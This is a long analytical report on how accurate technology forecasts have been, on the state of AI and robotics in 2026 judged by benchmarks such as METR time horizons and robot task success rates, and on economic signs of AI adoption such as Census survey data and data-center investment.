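American aviation officials in the 1960s expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. British Airways and Air France flew 14 Concordes between them until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Reactors and Concorde both worked, but high costs, and in Concorde's case noise, kept them from spreading as far as people had expected.

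Steven Schnaars, who later co-wrote the review of early computer forecasts, estimated that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets ever materialize, according to Woudhuysen's *Back to the future again*.

The table shows why the successes alone are not enough. Both histories in it are invented.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that transformed the economy | 10 | 10 |
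| Those among them with few early uses | 9 | 9 |
| Technologies that did not | 20 | 1,000 |
| Those among them with few early uses | 18 | 900 |
| **Share of successes that had few early uses** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Share of technologies with few early uses that succeeded** | **33%** | **1%** |

Someone who knows only about the successes can't tell these histories apart. In both, 90 percent of the failures also had few early uses, so counting early uses would not help anyone predict which technologies would succeed. That supports the view that narrowness is weak evidence against AI, but it gives no reason to think AI will do as well as electricity did.

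Skeptics can pick their examples just as easily. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on either side, consist of a few anecdotes. A fairer test is to collect the forecasts before checking how they turned out.

### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

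Wise found no significant difference between how often predictions of change and predictions of no change failed. If people generally gave present limits too much weight, predictions of no change should have failed more often. The result depends somewhat on when he checked, because with more time, undated predictions of change can come true and predictions of no change can become false.

Forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and their knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. That is a reason to judge Brooks and Gordon by their arguments and records instead of their credentials.

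### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast as "Bingo," "Okay," "Not Yet," "Oops" or "What?" About 45 percent received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

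The judges gave their highest grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their lowest to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defense.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more than 45 percent confident in their list. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of its estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks they meant this literally, because they added a second list of "less likely" innovations with chances of roughly 17 to 83 percent. More than 83 percent of the first list should therefore have come true.

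About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than 50 percent in any other field. Albright suggests that the steady improvement of computer chips may have made that field easier to predict. Some of its forecasts were also fairly safe, because American companies had been installing computers by the thousand since the 1950s.

Kay drew a related conclusion from the futurology of the 1960s. He thought electronics was an exception whose progress had misled people about how fast everything else was changing. On this view, the success of computers is poor evidence about technologies that do not depend on them.

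### Why one review found half right and another a tenth

Old forecasts are harder to grade than these percentages suggest. Muehlhauser found that many are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines." Whether Deep Blue fulfills that depends on what counts as a high-IQ machine. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. The studies rarely compared forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, so it is hard to know whether 45 percent is a good score.

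Two later reviews reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to examine the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions. Arb graded hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks, according to Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. Of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky thought this record was fine, especially Asimov's, because many of Asimov's correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious.

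The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that their record was poor. Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10 percent, while Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent.

Part of the gap arises because the studies graded different people. Kurzweil applied one idea, accelerating growth, to almost everything. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

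How strictly predictions are graded probably matters more. An admirer of Kurzweil's credited him with 86 percent accuracy, but when Luu checked the list cited for that figure, he got 7 percent. Luu grades predictions as written, so a prediction with the right general idea but the wrong date or details fails. He scores nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 at 50 percent as written, but seven or eight of them would pass with credit for getting the direction right.

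Arb's graders had to interpret predictions too. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, often smirked at a claim and then realized it had come true under another name. Readers disputed some of the grades. In 1949, Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. Arb marked him wrong because he seemed to mean trips for ordinary people, but one reader pointed out that Sputnik flew in 1957.

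Because scores depend this much on the grader, the direction of the errors is more useful than the percentage. The futurists Luu studied usually expected far too much change. But people rarely become famous futurists by predicting that little will happen, so these errors are weak evidence about what engineers or economists expected.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking precise questions, collecting probabilities and waiting for the outcomes. Philip Tetlock and colleagues did this with questions from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully answered until 2022. Their study, *Long range subjective probability*, covers changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, but not new technology.

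### The 2022 tournament

The best test so far that does cover technology is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were specialists in various fields and "superforecasters," people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows some of these. The first four rows give the probability that each group assigned to what happened, and the last two give median forecasts.

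| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
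| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tons | 600,000 tons | 10,000 tons |

The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. They gave too much weight to how poor language models were at mathematics in 2022, and too little to how expensive green hydrogen was then.

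The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in every row of the table. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, so generally expecting more progress did not improve accuracy overall.

The four AI results are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than they seem, because they are not independent. All four depended on language models improving quickly, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. Part of that mistake may have been underestimating growth in spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that they expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while the research group Epoch AI assumed 34 to 91 percent.

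Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming that present conditions will last therefore works fairly well on average for forecasts three years ahead, although it would have been badly wrong about AI.

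The participants' accuracy on these questions about 2025 had almost no correlation with how worried they were about risks up to 2100.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the coming year in AI, and 421 did. Most followed AI and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI published the results.

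| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
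| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts predicted the pace of test scores fairly well but underestimated revenue by almost half. The outdated starting figure they received explains only some of the error. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

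*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted faster progress in most areas than occurred in its first year. Their follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), estimates that measured progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For instance, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

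Early forecasts for 2026, by contrast, have underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI programming had improved faster than its authors expected. In January, the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, expected that length to reach 24 hours by December. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that a model released in February reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks that long. Cotra nonetheless raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

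Something similar happened to a panel that the same institute surveyed in April and May. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a test of Anthropic's Mythos model gave 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The share of experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be that of a "technology of the century," the category that includes electricity, had also risen from 38 to 53 percent in nine months.

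In an earlier round, the panel's experts and superforecasters had both given about a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven famous math problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The figure may understate how capable the panel expected AI to become, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave 40 percent himself and thought the wait might have lowered other people's answers.

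### A bias that depends on the technology

These studies suggest that people have no general habit of taking present limits too seriously. Wise did not find one, and Kahn and Wiener, like the futurists Luu studied, mostly expected too much. The superforecasters made both mistakes in one tournament. The direction of the error seems to depend on the technology. Forecasters have tended to be right about computing or to expect too little of it, and to expect too much where progress meant building new kinds of plants and aircraft or changing the human body.

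The evidence for this pattern is mainly one list from 1967 and a few questions from 2022, and the pattern has exceptions. Simon's forecasts for AI were decades too early, and the promises about driverless cars failed even though the cars run on software. If the pattern holds, robots are probably more like hydrogen and Concorde than like language models, at least until their measured performance starts to improve as quickly as that of language models.

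Extending a trend did well in the tournament, but only over about three years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much longer extrapolation by the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s he noticed that coal output kept doubling, took this as a model for progress in general, and calculated that technological change would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society often disagree less about the machines than about which historical pattern will continue. The 2022 results support trusting the recent trend in AI for a few years, but they can't justify extending it to 2045.

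A forecast of transformative automation is also a forecast about a technology's effects, the kind Wise found least reliable. The 2025 survey is a small recent example. Its median forecast was within a point of the actual result on FrontierMath but was off by $14 billion on revenue.

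## How narrow AI and robots are in 2026

In the slides for his March 2021 lecture in Tokyo, Gordon listed things that AI and robots could not do. His claims were specific enough to check now, and the table compares six of them with the state of AI and robotics in late 2026.

| Claim in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Skilled engineers must custom-build every AI application | No longer true of most work with text and code |
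| An AI program does only a few of the tasks in an occupation | No longer true of many office jobs, though models do some of the tasks badly |
| AI cannot adapt to entirely new situations | No longer true of puzzles on a screen, often still true of real work |
| Robots in Amazon's warehouses only move shelves, and people pick the goods | Robots now do some of the picking |
| A robot takes 20 minutes to assemble an IKEA chair | No robot can yet assemble furniture that it has not trained on |
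| Outside factories, robots are bad at anything that needs a human hand | Still largely true |

### One model for many tasks

Gordon's slides already mentioned the technology that would make his claims about software obsolete. They described a program with 175 billion adjustable parameters that could write a mystery in the style of Harry Potter. This was evidently GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. Gordon commented that correct grammar doesn't guarantee meaning, and gave the example "It takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to Route 17." The criticism was fair, but how OpenAI had built GPT-3 turned out to matter more than the quality of its sentences.

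Developers of a language model start with pretraining, in which a large neural network predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve the predictions. Predicting well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, so the network learns a little about many tasks without needing labeled examples of each one. The developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on problems whose answers a computer can check. After that, a user can give the model a new task just by describing it.

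For written work, pretraining also solved what Gordon called AI's first problem, "never enough data," by using text that people had already written for other reasons. Companies still pay engineers to connect a model to their records and test it, but this custom work is now much more like installing business software.

Gordon also considered entirely new situations "an enormous challenge for AI." ARC-AGI-3 tests how well programs handle novelty by measuring how efficiently they learn to solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9 percent and needed about half as many actions per level as people, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It used connecting software that other developers can't use, and scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. The puzzles also follow fixed rules, so even a perfect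 score would not show that a model could help a customer whose flight has been canceled, which was Gordon's example.

### How much work a model can do

OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest of the well-known tests. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. According to Epoch AI, a specialist ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert. *GDPVAL* (Arora 2025) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 70.9 percent, counting ties as successes. OpenAI's updated results put the best model at roughly 74 percent. No program in 2016 could have attempted more than a handful of these tasks.

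The nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The table combines figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) with the latest one from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

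| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 4,800-fold in just under four years, doubling about every four months. The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones, because the task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contained few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a new set with much longer tasks.

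A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most employers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 at 80 percent success. For someone who can't check every result, that figure is more useful than the 12-hour one.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test made up of 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed, worth $600 each on average. Human graders judge whether the AI's work would be at least as good for a client as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out in 2025. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

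A model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index because most GDPval tasks require a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require many pieces that work together. GDPval is better evidence of how many occupations a model can help with, and the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of how often it could replace the worker.

### What remains uneven

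The most impressive results are in mathematics and programming. A year after AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that GPT-6.2 Astra surpassed the best human intelligence in some fields. The blogger thezvi quotes Brown in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but adds that it often fails to work out what the user wanted.

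METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Such training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as in choosing a research direction.

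Tests with checkable answers therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary work AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues this from data that OpenAI and Google collected on their own staff's use of AI, finding that real work is much messier than test tasks and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than extending METR's trend would predict. Similarly, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

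These are weaknesses of a broad system. A model that fails at five-sixths of freelance projects in many fields differs from a program that can only label photographs, because its developers can improve it in all those fields at once. The rise from 2.5 to 16.1 percent came from general models, without a separate program for each kind of project.

### What robots can pick, assemble and fold

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) grades robots on whether they can do each of 14 practical tasks without human control. The results show which of Gordon's claims about robots still hold.

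Warehouse picking has changed the most. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, picks items as varied as books and bags of candy from storage at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Vulcan works in an area closed to people and signals for help with the few items it can't handle.

Robots have made less progress on assembling a chair. Rivière and Denain allow a robot to take four times as long as a person, as Gordon's robot did, but require it to assemble a piece of furniture it has never trained on. The closest attempt they found was a robot in Berkeley that positions one kind of wooden plank while a person drives the screws.

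Robots' results on other manual jobs vary widely. The table gives results that companies reported for their own robots, taken from Rivière and Denain, Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

| Task | Company | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels for commercial laundries | DYNA Robotics | 99% |
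| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% |
| Folding jeans and similar items | Physical Intelligence | 75% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Google DeepMind | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Google DeepMind | 36% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Google DeepMind | 40% |
| Tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in unfamiliar homes | Figure | 56% |

The robots do best when the objects are all alike. The gap between the two light bulb tasks is probably because screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, and a small error there ruins the attempt.

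Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a similar contrast between tests. The best robot programs succeeded 89.4 percent of the time on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks, up from 48 percent in 2022, according to ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보* (2026). The best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of 1,000 household tasks, was 12.4 percent, according to Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*. The failure rate on RLBench fell by about four-fifths, nearly as steeply as in the ImageNet contest ten years earlier, and the improvement was just as poor a guide to performance on other tasks.

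### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of data

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning, in his view, seems hard because it evolved too recently for people to be very good at it.

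Robots in 2026 fit the paradox only partly. At a competition in Beijing, a humanoid ran 100 meters in under nine seconds, faster than any person ever has. The fastest robot the year before took more than 20 seconds. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes one robotics executive's explanation: "the floor doesn't do anything." A flat track is predictable, but a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all react differently when a robot picks them up. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says it is very difficult for a robot even to pick up a Coke can.

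Developers of language models could draw on decades of online text, but no comparable record exists of the forces and finger movements people use at work. So robot companies have to produce most of their data themselves, often by having a person steer a robot through the same task repeatedly. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence recorded 176 successful attempts, about eight hours of data.

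Robot companies have nevertheless adopted the method that made software broad, which is to pretrain one model on many kinds of data and then adapt it. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which an adapted general model matched or beat single-task programs on nearly every task. But companies still have to train the general model separately for each difficult job. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that is still narrow by this report's definition. It took about 40 seconds to deliver each box, and its maker had to retrain it for every new product.

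### Forty failures in a shift

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). DeepMind calls this a pilot test and offers the model only to its robotics partners.

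If 96 percent is the success rate for each pick, the robot would fail 40 times in a shift of 1,000 picks. The table shows the effect of higher success rates.

| Success rate per pick | Failures in 1,000 picks | Chance of 50 picks in a row without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 13% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% |

Forty failures in an eight-hour shift is one every 12 minutes. How much that matters depends on the consequences of each failure. If a worker can fix each one in a minute, one person could look after up to 12 robots, and the factory might still save money. But if a missing bracket stops the production line, a 96 percent success rate is too low to be useful. Robots that notice and correct their own mistakes don't need as high a success rate, and DeepMind says Apollo 2 filled gaps in the trays by itself.

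Proving high reliability also takes many trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot with a 90 percent success rate over 70 trials could have a true rate from 80.5 to 95.9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 picks, an engineer would need to see about 3,000 picks without a failure, and few demonstrations come close to that.

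Most robots at work avoid these problems by doing something simpler. Market Business News cites a count of five million industrial robots in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The great majority follow a fixed program or a human operator's commands, much as Gordon described. Amazon has more than a million robots, most of which have little autonomy. Humanoid robots are still mainly in trials. In a ten-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, one of Figure's robots moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 an hour.

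### Language models in control of robots

Because general models now do so much office work, researchers have tried using them to control robots. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Separate software kept it balanced. The firm gave each model five practice runs per task, then tested it with the rooms and lighting changed.

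*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that the best of nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked only five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without using its fingers.

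Whole jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, another simulated test from the same month, has 16 complete workflows based on real occupations, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them using free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models completed any when they had to use a realistic robot body, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026). Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 single steps that the testers had set up in advance, so much of the difficulty is in completing many steps in a row.

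These tests measure the control software as well as the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that language models mostly fail when they move a robot's joints directly, but can do real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. In an experiment with real robot arms, new control tools raised Astra's success rate at standing three bottles upright from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, with no change to the model. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the average cost of the AI fell from $164 to about $13, which is still expensive for this task.

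Astra even briefly led a test called RoboDojo, ahead of models made specifically for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and poorly on those that needed precision. If the test had included a few more precision tasks, Astra would not have come first. The author doubts that anyone knows how quickly robots in general are improving.

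### More data or better hands

Researchers disagree about whether more data will be enough to give robots skillful hands. The best evidence that data helps is Figure's result in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained with Figure's large collection of data on human behavior succeeded in 56 percent of trials, while a model trained without it, but under otherwise identical conditions, succeeded in 9 percent. Figure ran the comparison itself, but the difference is very large.

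When the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoids in September 2025, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence completed ten of them in three and a half months. One was opening a lock with a key, which Holson considered extremely hard for a robot that can't sense force. That success counts somewhat against Brooks's view that robots need a much better sense of touch. But the robots succeeded only about half the time, took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task, and were not shown opening locks they hadn't trained on. Holson set harder challenges in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg, and Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them by September.

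Those who stress hardware point out that physical skills are hard to copy from one machine to another. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, says a robot with touch sensors in its fingers and one that relies on cameras may need to fold the same shirt differently, and a humanoid also has to keep its balance. A company can copy a language model to a million computers, but it may have to teach a skill again for each new hand design. DeepMind has made this easier. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says one of its models can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

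Both sides may be right about different tasks. Folding a towel mostly requires seeing where the cloth is, so more recordings should help. Screwing in a bulb depends on feeling whether the thread has caught. An experiment like Figure's that kept the data the same but turned touch sensors on for one robot and off for another would test Brooks's view much more directly than another demonstration.

How soon robots could spread depends partly on whether the main obstacle is data or hands. If it is data, each robot at work can record more, and progress could speed up quickly. If it is hands, engineers have to design sensors and fingers that are sensitive, cheap and tough enough for years of work, and factories then have to build them in large numbers.

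### Two speeds since 2016

In 2016, AlphaGo could only play Go. Within about six years, one model could write, translate and program, and over the next four years the length of the software tasks such models could complete grew several thousandfold. AI no longer needs a separate program for each task done on a computer. Models are still better at some tasks than others, but on the Remote Labor Index that unevenness is shrinking fast.

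Robots have changed much more slowly. The winner of the Pentagon's 2015 robot contest took about nine times as long as Gordon thought a person would need, and Rivière and Denain found that robots in 2026 were still typically three to ten times slower than people. The newer robots do harder things, often without remote control, so speed alone understates their progress. But most robots at work still repeat one task in a place arranged for them, and the general models that might replace their programs are reliable only at simple jobs.

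In 2016, one reason to doubt that transformation was near was that every AI program did only one thing. That reason no longer applies to office work, but much of it still applies to the low-paid manual jobs that Gordon thought were beyond AI, which by his count make up 44 percent of employment.

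## Which economic signs would show wide use coming, and what they show now

A single AI model can now do many kinds of office work, but firms could take anywhere from five to fifty years to reorganize around it. Economic statistics can help narrow that range only if today's figures would differ depending on whether the reorganization will be fast or slow.

The table covers three cases, in which a productivity surge on the scale of electrification begins in about five years, begins in about 25 years, or never comes. The expected readings are rough judgments based mainly on how electricity and computers spread.

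| Sign | Surge about 5 years off | About 25 years off | Not coming | When it moves | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Many, rising fast | Few or many | Few or many | Up to decades before | 24.6% of American firms, up from 17.3% eleven months earlier |
| Depth of use | Many firms have reorganized around AI | Few have | Few have | Several years before | Executives use AI 1.5 hours a week on average |
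| AI revenue | Large and growing fast | Small or growing slowly | Levels off | Several years before | About $30 billion a year for three developers at the end of 2025 |
| Investment in AI | Very high | Low, or high before a slump | Low, or high before a slump | Several years before | $755 billion forecast for five companies in 2026 |
| Jobs in exposed occupations | Hiring slows in many of them | Little change | Little change | A few years before, or during the surge | Little overall effect, some signs among young workers |
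| Growth in output per hour | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | During the surge | 2.1% over the past year |
| Capital's share of income | On its old trend or slightly above | On its old trend | On its old trend | During the surge or later | High, but on its old trend |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Slightly high, or very high before explosive growth | Normal | Normal | Up to ten years before | Somewhat high |

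### Adoption and depth of use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charts the same survey by firm size and finds that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

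Older Census figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function. The new wording creates a jump when the two series are joined.

A firm counts as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so the number of firms using AI can rise quickly without much changing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

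With so little use, large effects would be surprising. The 1.5 hours is about 4 percent of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what executives got done in that time, their total output would rise by less than 4 percent. Electric motors supplied a similar share of American factory power in 1899, twenty years before the productivity surge. The comparison with motors is loose, since executives may use AI less than programmers do, and AI use could grow faster than motor use did.

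The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 percent a year. That is far more than Acemoglu's estimate, but only about half of what the weaker general-purpose technologies of the past added to annual growth.

Small firms also use AI widely but not deeply. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 businesses that had been through the bank's training program, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their main operations (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026). These firms chose to join a business program, so they probably adopt new tools more readily than most. Among the firms using AI, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 percent in two years, so use is becoming more varied as well as more common.

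### Investment and revenue

Capital spending by the five companies that build most AI data centers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Company and analyst forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion. This growth removes one of Gordon's reasons for doubting AI's importance, which was that the world spent only $35 billion on it in 2018.

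Gordon counted spending on AI, while the newer figures also include things like Amazon's warehouses. But if the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 was their ordinary spending, about $600 billion of the 2026 total is new, which is 17 times Gordon's figure. The $755 billion total equals 13.7 percent of American private investment in buildings, equipment and software, although some of it is spent abroad.

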